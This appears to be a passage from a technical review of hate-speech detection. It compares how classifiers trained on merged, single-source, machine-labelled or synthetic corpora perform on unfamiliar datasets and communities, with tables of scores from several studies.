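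The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for two of the models, both adapted to tweets. Each average covers 12 test sets, one per source. The column without the East Asian corpus is calculated from the published scores.

| Training data | Tweets | Average over 12 sources | Average without East Asian corpus | Independent test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TimeLMs* | | | | |
| All sources | 58,213 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 63.7 |
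| Balanced sample of all sources | 1,146 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 70.6 |
| Best single source (Waseem, 2016) | 1,147 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 59.3 |
| *BERTweet* | | | | |
| All sources | 58,213 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 61.0 |
| Balanced sample of all sources | 5,290 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| Best single source (Measuring Hate Speech) | 5,291 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 58.6 |

Antypas and Camacho-Collados conclude from gaps like the one between 70.7 and 61.0 that combining datasets makes a classifier robust. However, the merged training data included tweets from all 12 test sources, while the single-source training data covered only one. The average therefore does not measure how the merged classifier would do on a source missing from its training data.

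Averaged over the 12 sources, the TimeLMs model scored 9.7 points higher after merged training than after training on Waseem's 1,147 tweets, but the East Asian corpus accounts for nearly half of that gap. In that corpus, 97% of the test tweets are hateful, and the merged version scored 68.0 while the Waseem version scored 9.8 because it flagged almost nothing. Without that corpus, the gap shrinks to 5.3 points. The Waseem version beat the merged version on five of the 12 sources, four of which it had not been trained on.

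The balanced sample is the better test of variety because it is the same size as the single source. It beat the single source by three points with TimeLMs, but this advantage disappears without the East Asian corpus, as it does with RoBERTa. With BERTweet, whose samples were almost five times as large, a 7.5-point advantage remains. Some of that may come from the balanced sample's equal class sizes, which the single sources did not have.

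Merging corpora did little to improve a model's score on a source it had already been trained on. BERTweet scored 89.3 on Measuring Hate Speech after training on that corpus alone and 87.7 after training on all the corpora. On tweets about the 2020 US election, BERT's score fell from 73.5 to 60.5.

The independent test set comes from outside the 13 corpora. Antypas and Camacho-Collados searched for tweets posted on International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022, and one expert labelled 200 of them. Dropping the uncertain cases left 171 tweets, of which 20 were hateful. On this set, all five classifiers scored 7 to 22 points higher after training on the small balanced sample than after training on all the data.

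The five results all depend on the same 20 hateful tweets, so they support balancing less strongly than they appear to. For a classifier that finds 10 of them and wrongly flags 10 other tweets, finding one more adds about two points of macro-F1. The 6.9-point advantage with TimeLMs therefore corresponds to finding three or four more hateful tweets.

### Leaving the test source out

Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, trained one BERT model on eight of nine English datasets at a time, with a separate output layer for each dataset's own categories. They then added a new output layer that sorted posts into harmful and harmless, and tested the model on the ninth dataset. For comparison, they trained BERT on each dataset alone and tested it on every other one.

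The average and best single-source scores in the table come from those pairwise tests. The last column gives the score for always predicting the larger class.

| Held-out dataset | Trained on the other eight | Best single source | Average single source | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 68.2 | 63.5 | 52.9 | 45.4 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 38.0 | 60.5 | 51.9 | 40.5 |
| Reddit | 84.6 | 83.8 | 57.6 | 43.3 |
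| Gab | 87.4 | 80.8 | 61.7 | 36.6 |
| Fox News comments | 61.5 | 57.4 | 52.0 | 42.4 |
| Stormfront | 68.3 | 56.5 | 49.1 | 47.2 |
| HASOC 2019 | 53.1 | 59.6 | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| HatEval | 64.5 | 58.6 | 54.0 | 36.8 |
| US public figures | 61.8 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 46.9 |
| **Average** | **65.3** | **64.1** | **53.4** | **42.0** |

Merged training beat the average single source by 12 points, which is good evidence that variety helps on unfamiliar data. It beat the best single source by only one point on average, but the 12-point gain is more relevant in practice because developers cannot know in advance which source will work best for a new community.

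The merged classifier did comparatively badly on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, scoring 38.0, which is lower than the score for calling every tweet harmless. Yuan and Rizoiu's paper gives 50.0 for the same test elsewhere. They attribute the poor result to the dataset's unusual labelling, which they think a general model cannot match.

The two highest scores, on Reddit and Gab, overstate how well merged training works on new communities. Both datasets come from one study, whose researchers searched the two sites with the same list of hateful keywords and hired annotators on the same crowdsourcing site. When either dataset is held out, the other stays in the training data. A model trained on Gab alone already scored 83.8 on Reddit, so the other seven datasets added less than a point to the Reddit score. Without Reddit and Gab, the average for merged training falls from 65.3 to 59.3.

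Yuan and Rizoiu also tested their method with the target dataset included in training. Their HatEval results roughly separate two possible reasons that merged training succeeds, which are the variety of its sources and the presence of the test source among them. Training on a single other source scored 54.0 on average, training on the eight others together scored 64.5, and training that included HatEval scored 75.3, so each step added about 11 points. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, including the dataset raised the score to 80.2, probably because the model had then trained on tweets from the two accounts that wrote most of the dataset's hateful tweets, as well as on labels that followed the same rules.

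Dang and colleagues provide a second comparison. They trained BERT on seven of their sixteen datasets, then on all sixteen, and tested both versions on the same posts.

| Test set | Trained on seven datasets | Trained on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| *Apparently among the seven* | | |
| HateXplain | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| Sexism | 85.9 | 84.5 |
| Covid-19 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| US election | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| *Apparently not among the seven* | | |
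| HatEval (English) | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| AbusEval | 52.1 | 68.6 |
| Davidson | 49.4 | 91.4 |

The grouping is inferred from the scores. If it is right, adding nine datasets brought no average improvement on the four test sets whose sources the model had already been trained on, but raised scores by 17 to 42 points on the three from new sources. The largest gain is on Davidson's tweets, 83% of which count as hate in this merger. Always answering "hate" would score 45 on these tweets, so the first model had learned almost nothing that worked on them.

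Another result from the same experiment suggests that more varied training data can help. Dang and colleagues added about 46,000 web texts, labelled by the language model Qwen2.5-14B, to the seven datasets. None of the added texts came from Davidson's corpus, yet the score on its tweets rose from 49.4 to 78.4. The scores on HatEval and AbusEval changed by less than two points, so the benefit depended heavily on the target corpus.

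These tests support both explanations, but not equally. Training on varied sources gives an advantage over training on a single arbitrary source, about 12 points in the only full set of held-out-source tests here. Including the test source in the training data helps at least as much where researchers measured it, and several times more when that source has unusual labels. On a new community, a merged classifier will probably score closer to the 59 to 65 from the held-out tests than to the 80s that random pooled splits produce. Testing it on a few hundred labelled posts from that community would show which range applies.

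### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Jaf and Barakat (2023), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets*, balanced the classes in ten datasets, trained a BERT model on 80% of each, and tested every model on all ten. They report weighted F1, which equals macro-F1 when classes are balanced. The models scored between 0.70 and 0.93 on the dataset they were trained on, but averaged between 0.36 and 0.66 on the other nine.

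A large collection of tweets with images by Gomez and colleagues has the lowest average, possibly because of a mistake. The model trained on these tweets scored 0.25 on posts from Gab and 0.29 on Davidson's tweets, below the 0.33 that a model would score on balanced data by always giving the same answer. A model can score that low only if it tends to give the opposite of the correct answer. The paper lists 112,787 of the tweets as hateful in one place and as harmless in another, so the label column may have been reversed. Without this dataset, the average is 0.84 on a model's own dataset and 0.61 on the others, where random guessing would score 0.50.

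The best training set was a Gab collection of 4,696 posts after balancing, while the largest, with 92,042 posts, ranked seventh of ten. Training on Davidson's tweets gave the highest score on a set's own test data (0.93) but only 0.58 on other datasets. Jaf and Barakat had removed the tweets labelled offensive but not hateful, which left the easier task of separating hateful tweets from inoffensive ones.

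Results for the same pair of datasets can vary between studies. According to Yuan and Rizoiu, Swamy and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT scored 69 when trained on Davidson's tweets and tested on Waseem and Hovy's, and 53 the other way round. Yuan and Rizoiu's own BERT models scored 56 and 61 respectively, so the second direction scored higher. Cross-dataset scores evidently depend on details such as the label mapping and which tweets survive in each copy of the data, so a ten-point difference between two papers is weak evidence about their classifiers.

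Newer and larger models generally transfer better. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained models on Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain or Stormfront and tested them on the other two, on the small dataset ETHOS, and on HateCheck. BERT's average AUC on the four other datasets was 13 to 18 points lower than on its training dataset. For Gemma 3 12B, an open language model with about a hundred times as many parameters, the drop was 2 to 7 points. Large models can still transfer poorly, however. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on HateXplain had an AUC of 0.92 on that dataset and 0.52 on HateCheck, which is close to guessing.

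### Adding other people's data to one's own

A site that has labelled some of its own posts may want to add public datasets to its training data. Shahi and Majchrzak (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data*, tested this approach with 1,892 English YouTube comments. They set aside 30% for testing, trained a compact version of BERT on the rest, and repeated the training with one public corpus added at a time. They also measured how similar each corpus was to the comments by comparing numerical representations of the texts.

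| Added corpus | Similarity to the YouTube comments | Recall on hate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Davidson (Twitter) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| HASOC 2019 (Twitter) | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| HatEval (Twitter) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Gab | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Two of the six added corpora improved the classifier's score, two lowered it, and two made little difference. Shahi and Majchrzak conclude that adding similar content improves the classifier. That fits four of the corpora, but the Wikipedia comments were the second most similar and lowered the score by ten points. Recall ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 even though the researchers had balanced the classes, so each added corpus changed how readily the classifier flagged a comment. With at most 568 test comments, differences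 of two or three points could be due to chance.

In German, the model trained on the YouTube comments alone scored 0.71, higher than the 0.68 that the paper's abstract presents as the best German score from combining datasets.

Bokaei and colleagues found a similar mix of gains and losses across 14 languages, each with its own dataset. Compared with training on one language alone, training on the full pool raised macro-F1 by five points for Spanish and two for English, but lowered it by 16 for Persian and Malay. Giving every language 2,000 posts only reduced these losses to 13 and 15 points, so unequal dataset sizes explain little of the drop. Transfer was best predicted by how closely two languages are related, while overlap in collection dates and differences in dataset size were weaker predictors. Because each language's dataset has its own labelling rules, the study cannot fully separate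 the effect of language from that of the dataset.

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) puts more weight on class shares. It tested classifiers on English, French and Arabic posts, of which between 11.8% and 27.3% were harmless, and identified this imbalance as the decisive factor in how well they transferred. Differences in transfer scores between languages can therefore have little to do with the languages themselves.

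### One day of Twitter

Most of the tests above use datasets collected by searching for hate. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead sampled from all roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. It drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking Twitter populations, in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

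The researchers tested publicly available classifiers on these samples, on pooled academic datasets and on HateCheck. They measured average precision by ranking the posts from most to least hateful according to the classifier and averaging the precision at each hateful post. Across all models and languages, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

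These figures show what a moderator would experience, but they don't isolate how much worse the classifiers became, because average precision also depends on the prevalence of hate speech. A random ranking has an average precision equal to that prevalence, which is about 69% for HateCheck's English sentences and below 1% for the random tweets. The table gives the result for the best model in each English-language sample.

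| Sample | Hateful tweets | Best model | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English | 0.4% | Perspective | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| United States | 0.5% | Perspective | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| India | 1.7% | Perspective | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | Nigerian classifier | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | Perspective | 31.6% | 9.1% |

Perspective is a Google service for scoring toxic comments. Its score of 10.1% on the English tweets is about 25 times that of a random ranking, but most of the tweets it ranks highest are still not hateful. The academic scores may also be too high, because developers may have trained some of the public classifiers on datasets in the academic pool.

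Tonneau and colleagues looked for causes beyond low prevalence. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-ranked tweets were offensive but attacked no group. Across samples, such tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, so confusing the two hurts performance more on a real platform than in a dataset with similar numbers of each. Merged corpora that count offensive posts as hate train classifiers to confuse them.

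The targets of hate differ too. Political hate made up as much as 66% of the hateful tweets in German, but academic datasets seldom cover it. Detection tended to be better when a sample's targets were closer to those that academic datasets concentrate on (a correlation of 0.76 over the 12 samples). The number of labelled posts available did not significantly predict detection (−0.47). These results support choosing sources by what they cover instead of by size.

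Tonneau and colleagues suggest that detection works better in India because academic datasets cover its main forms of hate, such as attacks on Muslims. Prevalence may also explain part of the difference, since hate is more than three times as common in the Indian sample as in the American one. If average precision behaved like precision at a single threshold, moving the American result to the Indian prevalence would raise it from 12% to about 33%, two thirds of the way to the Indian result of 43%.

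The share of hate that moderators would find with a given review workload depends less on prevalence. If they read the 10% of tweets that the best model ranks highest, they would find 70% to 90% of the hate in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. The result for most samples is close to the 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate used earlier to illustrate low precision. In English, moderators would have to read 5.1 million tweets a day to cover the top 10%. Reading the top 1% would find only 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples.

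HateDay covers one platform on one day, and some of its samples contain very little hate. The Kenyan sample, for example, has only 31 hateful tweets. The results for individual countries are therefore uncertain, but the gap between academic and random data appears in every language and country tested.

### Where the English data come from

American and British authors account for 73% of the English datasets, compared with 2% for India, 1% for Nigeria and 0.3% for Pakistan, according to figures El-Bahnasawi quotes from *From Languages to Geographies*. Merging more English datasets does not correct this skew, because nearly all of them have it.

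On the Nigerian sample in HateDay, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective, which led on the other English-language samples. Part of the advantage may come from similar annotation guidelines, since Tonneau and colleagues based theirs partly on those used for the classifier's training data. The sample also contains only about 60 hateful tweets. Even so, a difference this large suggests that a classifier for Nigeria needs Nigerian examples more than a larger pool of American ones.

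### Communities with their own rules

Communities on the same platform can use the same words differently. Antypas and Camacho-Collados cite two affectionate tweets, a birthday greeting and a message to a singer, that address the recipient with sexist insults. Their classifier trained only on HateXplain labelled both as sexism, while the one trained on all sources correctly labelled them harmless. The wider pool plausibly helped by including more examples of friendly swearing, but two tweets are too few to show how often it helps.

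Other posts cannot be judged from their words alone. In one tweet, the writer casually refers to an old man with a form of a racial slur. Annotators had labelled it racist, but the merged classifier labelled it harmless. The researchers note that it may well be harmless, depending on who wrote it and to whom. A classifier cannot learn this distinction from a merged corpus that keeps only the text and a label.

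Classifiers also make errors when a post's meaning depends on other text. In HateDay, many of the harmless tweets that classifiers ranked as most hateful quoted hate speech to report or criticise it. Others were replies that might be hateful when read with the tweet they answered. The Stormfront dataset has a separate label for sentences that are hateful only when read with their neighbours. Yuan and Rizoiu treated each sentence on its own and counted these as harmless, so a model trained on their version learns to classify such sentences as harmless.

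A classifier can flag people's posts as hateful because they talk about their own group. Yuan and Rizoiu ran their model on 305,235 tweets by 15 American public figures. Among the left-leaning ones, it flagged Ilhan Omar, a Muslim member of Congress, most often. The flagged tweets contained "muslim" or "muslims" 438 times, and Yuan and Rizoiu think that in many of them the model misclassified talk about Islam as attacks on it.

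None of these results show how well a classifier trained on one community performs in another on the same platform. The Reddit dataset in the held-out-source tests covers ten subreddits, including r/DankMemes, r/MensRights and r/TheDonald, but Yuan and Rizoiu report one score for all ten. Holding out each subreddit in turn would show whether local norms matter as much as the examples suggest.

The transfer between Reddit and Gab is indirect evidence that differences between communities may matter less than how researchers build a dataset. Gab's users are largely far-right and Reddit's are not, yet models trained on either dataset scored above 80 on the other. The two datasets share search terms and annotation procedures. HatEval and the Waseem and Hovy tweets both come from Twitter and both cover sexism, but models trained on one scored only 58 on the other. The shared search terms could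 also explain the high scores for Reddit and Gab, if the same keywords predict the label in both.

### Language models without task training

A large language model can label posts from a written instruction without training on a hate-speech corpus. This keeps it from learning a merged corpus's source artefacts, but it does not learn the annotators' rules either. Girón and colleagues compared this approach with training on a hate-speech dataset. The table gives the AUC for Gemma 3 12B without task training, and for Gemma 3 12B and BERT after training on a different hate-speech dataset. Scores are averaged where there were several such training sets.

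| Tested on | Gemma, untrained | Gemma, trained on another dataset | Gemma, trained on the same dataset | BERT, trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Stormfront | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ETHOS | 0.85 | 0.88 | – | 0.75 |
| HateCheck | 0.84 | 0.96 | – | 0.64 |

On every test, Gemma did better after training on an unrelated dataset than with no task training, so something it learned from one corpus applied to the others. Training on the dataset it was tested on added another 7 to 12 points where the researchers could measure it. Gemma with no task training still beat BERT on four of the five datasets that BERT had not trained on, so a small classifier trained on a different source may be worse than a general model given a written instruction.

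Results depend on the questions the model is asked. The untrained Gemma's AUC on HateXplain rose from 0.66 to 0.83 when it answered ten narrower questions about each post, such as whether the post targets a protected group, and a small decision tree trained on other datasets combined the answers.

Other comparisons also favour training. Bokaei and colleagues found that in all 14 languages, their trained models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, beat every untrained model tested, including OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. In Dang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B's score on English data rose from 69.4 to 78.6 after training on seven datasets, some of which also supplied test posts. In August 2024, Tonneau and colleagues found that an untrained Llama 3.1 8B had an average precision of 4.6% on the random English tweets, about half that of the best open classifier.

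These studies mostly used models small enough to run on one graphics card, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 could do considerably better without training on the task, particularly on posts that quote others or depend on context. They would still lack the definition of hate that a dataset's annotators used, so a fair comparison would give the models and the annotators the same definition.

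## Methods that reduce dependence on the artefacts

Deduplication and balancing within each source reduce artefacts by discarding posts. Other methods change how the classifier is trained, who labels the posts, or which extra posts are added to the training data, and some of these methods introduce new artefacts.

### A separate output for each source

A classifier can train on several corpora without a merged label. Yuan and Rizoiu did this by giving their shared BERT model a separate output layer, or head, for each dataset. The head for Davidson's tweets uses his three original categories, and the head for Waseem and Hovy's tweets chooses between racism, sexism and neither. Each head's error *L*ᵢ counts only posts from its own dataset, and training lowers the sum

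*L* = *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ

The corrections from all the heads update the shared model. The idea is older than BERT. Yin and Zubiaga's review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), describes a 2018 system that shared its lower layers between two hate-speech datasets, so that training on each would keep the model from overfitting to the other.

Giving each corpus its own head avoids label artefacts during training, because no post needs a label from another dataset's scheme. Recognising the source also does not help a head predict the label, because all the posts it receives come from the same corpus. Artefacts within a corpus remain, so the head for Waseem and Hovy's tweets can still treat "football" as a sign of sexism.

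Each head is trained on one dataset, so a post from a new community has no matching head. Yuan and Rizoiu tried two solutions. The first freezes the shared model and trains a new harmful-or-harmless head on the pooled posts. This again requires mapping the datasets' labels to two classes, with Davidson's offensive tweets counted as harmful, and it rewards the new head for recognising sources. The second combines the existing heads' predictions by vote. This gives a head trained on 1,251 Fox News comments the same influence as one trained on 26,157 Gab posts, whereas large datasets dominate the pooled head.

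On familiar datasets, the method scored higher than the published results of nine other systems in 12 of 18 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in five. The held-out-source tests compared it only with models trained on a single dataset, so they do not show how much the separate heads contribute. Measuring that would require a comparison with a model trained on the same posts with one merged label.

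### Training a model to hide the source

In source-invariant training, a second network tries to name the source of each post, and the main model learns to prevent it. Let *f* be the part of the main model that turns a post *x* into a list of numbers, *h* the part that predicts the label *y* from that list, and *d* the second network, which predicts the source *s* from the same list. The objective is

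min over *f*, *h* and max over *d* of: E[loss(*h*(*f*(*x*)), *y*)] − λ × E[loss(*d*(*f*(*x*)), *s*)]

where E is the average over the training posts. The second network raises this expression by getting better at naming sources. The main model lowers it by predicting labels well and by making the second network fail. The two take turns, and the number λ sets how much hiding the source counts against predicting the label.

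The method lowers accuracy when source and label are correlated. If the main model's lists of numbers contain no information about the source, they have the same distribution in every corpus, so *h* must flag the same share *q* of posts in each. Suppose again that corpora A and B have 1,000 posts each, with 900 hateful posts in A and 100 in B. The model then makes at least |900 − 1,000*q*| errors in A and at least |1,000*q* − 100| in B, which add up to at least 800 for any *q*. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 60%, even for a model that could otherwise recognise every hateful post.

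The same calculation for the unified Twitter set gives a best shared rate of about 31% and at least 16,000 errors in 83,230 tweets, which limits accuracy to 81%. The limit exists because whether a post is hateful is evidence of its source. In the two-corpus example, a hateful post is nine times as likely to come from A as from B, so a perfect hate detector's predictions would partly reveal the source. A detector that hides the source must therefore make some errors.

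A smaller λ hides less of the source information but also reduces hate-detection accuracy less. A better remedy is to have the second network, which predicts each post's source, compare only posts with the same label. A perfect hate detector would reveal nothing about the source within either group, so the penalty would no longer limit its accuracy. But this version needs both classes in every source, and some corpora in the unified Twitter set have few or no harmless tweets. It also assumes that "hateful" means the same thing in each source.

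Even if the adversarial network can't identify a text's source from the main model's internal representations, a stronger network might. This can be checked by freezing the main model after training, then training a new network to predict the source from those representations.

### Causal methods for several platforms

Paras Sheth and colleagues have developed related methods for moving a classifier between platforms, which try to separate the features that make a post hateful from those that are merely associated with a platform. *PEACE* (2023) trains a classifier on one platform, tests it on others, and guides it with two cues, sentiment and aggression, that should accompany hate on any platform. Neither cue is specific to hate. A furious complaint about an airline has both, and a politely worded claim that one ethnic group is inferior may have neither.

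*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (2023) splits the representation of each post into two parts. One describes the group under attack, which Sheth and colleagues treat as platform-dependent because users of different platforms attack different groups. The other holds the features that should work on every platform. Leaving out the first part may discard evidence as well as a shortcut, as masking identity words did in Ramponi and Tonelli's experiment.

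The splitting method needs to know which group each post attacks, but many datasets do not record this. *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (2024) removes that requirement. To check that the learned features are the same across platforms, Sheth and colleagues plotted 1,000 posts per platform in two dimensions and found that the platforms overlapped more than they did for HateBERT, a model pretrained on Reddit. This is weak evidence, because a two-dimensional plot of a representation with hundreds of dimensions can hide differences that a classifier would find. Training a network to predict the platform from the features would test the claim directly.

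### Debiasing without new labels

Other methods try to remove a bias automatically while keeping the existing labels. Some train a weak model on the suspicious words alone, then focus the main model on the posts the weak model misclassifies. Others drop the training posts that are easiest to label. In 2021 Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds on toxic-language data and found that they did little to stop classifiers from over-flagging identity words and African American English. Changing the labels worked better. The team used a language model to rewrite tweets in that dialect as standard English, and changed a toxic label when the rewritten tweet looked harmless.

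This is probably because these methods treat the labels as correct. If annotators too often label harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, a model that fits the labels well will reproduce the mistake, whichever posts are given more weight in training.

Garg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2022 survey. They note that debiasing methods borrowed from other language tasks have been less effective than expected on toxic speech, and link this to the subjectivity of the labels. They also describe "bias shift", in which a method moves the bias elsewhere. This affects methods that replace suspicious words with more general ones. For example, if 60 of 100 posts containing "Muslim" and 4 of 100 containing "Buddhist" are hateful, replacing both words with "religious person" gives 200 posts with the new phrase, of which 64 are hateful. Harmless posts about Buddhists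 then contain a phrase for which 32% of posts are hateful, compared with 4% for "Buddhist".

### New labels from language models

If the original labels are unreliable, a language model could relabel every post under one definition. This would remove artefacts caused by differences in the sources' labelling rules. The source would still predict the label, however, because Stormfront would have more hate than Wikipedia under any reasonable definition.

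The labels also depend on which model is used and what it is asked. Shubeli and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, label posts from three datasets and compared its confident answers with the human labels. The two conflicted for 7.3% of the posts from Davidson's data, 24.2% from HatEval and 35.2% from HateXplain. Nearly all the HateXplain conflicts were posts that the model labelled hateful and the annotators did not. Several of the ten prompts asked whether a sentence was "offensive or hateful", which is broader than HateXplain's category, so some of the conflicts probably come from different definitions.

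Using more models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six models and moderation tools judge 14,385 HateXplain posts. The best single judge had an F1 of 81.8, and requiring four of the six votes gave 82.1. About a quarter of the posts this panel flagged as hateful were harmless according to the annotators.

Dang and colleagues compared three ways of combining four open models. The first labelled a text as hate if at least two models did, the second averaged the models' probabilities, and the third used a combiner trained on seven human-labelled datasets to learn which model to trust and when. They then trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on the resulting labels for 240,647 web texts. The table gives its F1 on sixteen test sets.

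| Training labels | English | German | Vietnamese | Spanish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, seven datasets | 59.7 | 42.7 | 59.3 | 46.5 | 54.8 |
| Two votes of four | 61.9 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 35.2 | 56.5 |
| Average probability | 61.5 | 55.6 | 58.5 | 36.7 | 56.9 |
| Trained combiner | 67.3 | 64.4 | 58.3 | 48.1 | 63.1 |
| Human labels and trained combiner | 75.4 | 57.8 | 66.1 | 47.4 | 65.4 |

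The trained combiner gave the best machine labels overall, but it learned from datasets in which Dang and colleagues had counted offensive posts as hate. Its labels therefore apply that merged definition to the new texts. The test sets use the same mapping, which may explain some of the combiner's lead. The gain from adding its labels to the human ones also shrinks as models get larger, and for Qwen2.5-14B the overall score rose only from 76.1 to 76.7.

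Adding more machine-labelled text can also lower scores. The 46,000 web texts labelled by Qwen raised BERT's score on Davidson's tweets but lowered its average German score from 68.3 to 64.8.

### Ten questions instead of one

In the method called xList-Hate, Girón and colleagues never ask a language model whether a post is hate speech. They ask ten narrower questions in separate calls, so that one answer cannot influence another. The questions cover whether the post

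- targets a protected group
- is hostile towards that group
- uses a slur
- dehumanises the group
- blames it for social problems
- calls for its exclusion
- threatens or wishes it harm
- encourages violence
- expresses the writer's own view, as opposed to a quotation or satire
- would seem harmful to a reasonable member of the group

Each of the ten answers is recorded as a one or a zero. A small decision tree, trained on one labelled dataset, uses these values to classify the text. To apply another community's definition of hate speech, a developer only has to train a new tree, which takes almost no time.

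Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with training the same models directly on the same dataset. The table gives each model's average AUC on the four datasets it was not trained on, with the checklist first and direct training second.

| Model | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
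| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.81 |
| BERT | – / 0.74 | – / 0.69 | – / 0.67 |

Across eight language models and three training sets, the checklist performed best in 8 of the 24 comparisons. Its main advantage is avoiding collapses like Mistral 24B's after training on HateXplain.

The claim that the checklist is more robust rests largely on another measure, relative AUC, which divides the score on a new dataset by the score on the training dataset. This measure favours methods that score poorly on the training dataset. With Llama 3.2 1B trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist scores 0.64 on the training dataset and 0.68 on other data, for a relative AUC of 108%. Direct training scores 0.89 and 0.85, for a relative AUC of 99%, although it scores far higher than the checklist on every dataset.

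The checklist can also repeat the dialect bias. Girón and colleagues discuss a post containing a form of a racial slur that annotators had labelled harmless. The model answered that the post used a slur, expressed the writer's own view and dehumanised its target, so the tree classified it as hate. Girón and colleagues consider the human label a clear mistake. But the post uses "be" in a way typical of African American English, and many speakers of that dialect use this form of the slur without hostility, so the annotators may have been right.

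Making ten calls per post is also slow. Gemma 3 12B took 0.71 seconds to answer all ten questions on one graphics card, so a million posts would take about eight days.

### Generated posts in which no phrase predicts the label

Because of stereotypes, posts collected online will always link some phrases to some groups. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) therefore generated a training set. They started with PLEAD, a set of real posts in which annotators had marked phrases as targets, threats, dehumanising comparisons and so on. They then used a formal grammar to combine the phrases so that each appeared equally often with every target and in every class. "Are terrorists", for example, occurs as often with artists as with Muslims. The phrase's PMI with every class is therefore zero, and a model has to use the combination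 of phrases to classify a post correctly.

One language model drafted a post for each of 384,800 combinations, and GPT-3.5 made the drafts more fluent. The researchers then dropped the posts that lacked the required phrases, and the remaining 364,261 make up U-PLEAD.

A first experiment shows why the links matter. Calabrese and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to mark threats.

| Trained on | F1 on real posts | F1 on generated posts |
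|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Generated posts | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model trained on real posts missed known threats in unfamiliar sentences. For example, it detected "should be shot" after a homophobic insult but not in a sentence about Indigenous Australians.

On the full task, the generated posts helped less. When the researchers replaced 75% of the real training posts with generated ones, models that first marked the phrases and then derived the class lost less than two points on real posts, but models that chose the class directly lost 12. With no real training posts, the phrase-marking models lost nearly 30 points. On TARGET, a new benchmark of unfamiliar combinations, the 75% mixture raised scores by 2.5 to 3.4 points, to about 50 at best.

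The same two language models wrote U-PLEAD and TARGET, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with their style. The labels are also noisy. An expert who checked 800 TARGET posts found that 76% had the right class. In 29% of cases GPT-3.5 had tried to make a hateful post harmless, which can leave a hateful label on softened text. The mixture also made the phrase-marking models worse on posts that object to someone else's hateful remark, because the models marked more phrases of every kind and so flagged more of these harmless posts.

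### Posts written in the voice of invented people

Zhang and colleagues aimed for variety instead of exact balance. They had GPT-4o infer the likely writer of each of several hundred thousand hateful posts from 4chan's politics board, and added 200,000 general character sketches. From this pool they picked 2,285 characters that differed as much as possible. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each character gave a positive or negative view of one of 34 groups. Six judges labelled the 791,283 usable monologues, and the researchers drew a balanced training set of 67,452 from them.

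They fine-tuned existing hate-speech classifiers on this set and tested them on four benchmarks. HateBenchSet consists of text generated by language models, and the other three consist of posts by people. The last column averages the published F1 scores for those three.

| Classifier | F1 on generated text, before → after | F1 on human posts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
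| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, previously untrained for the task | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

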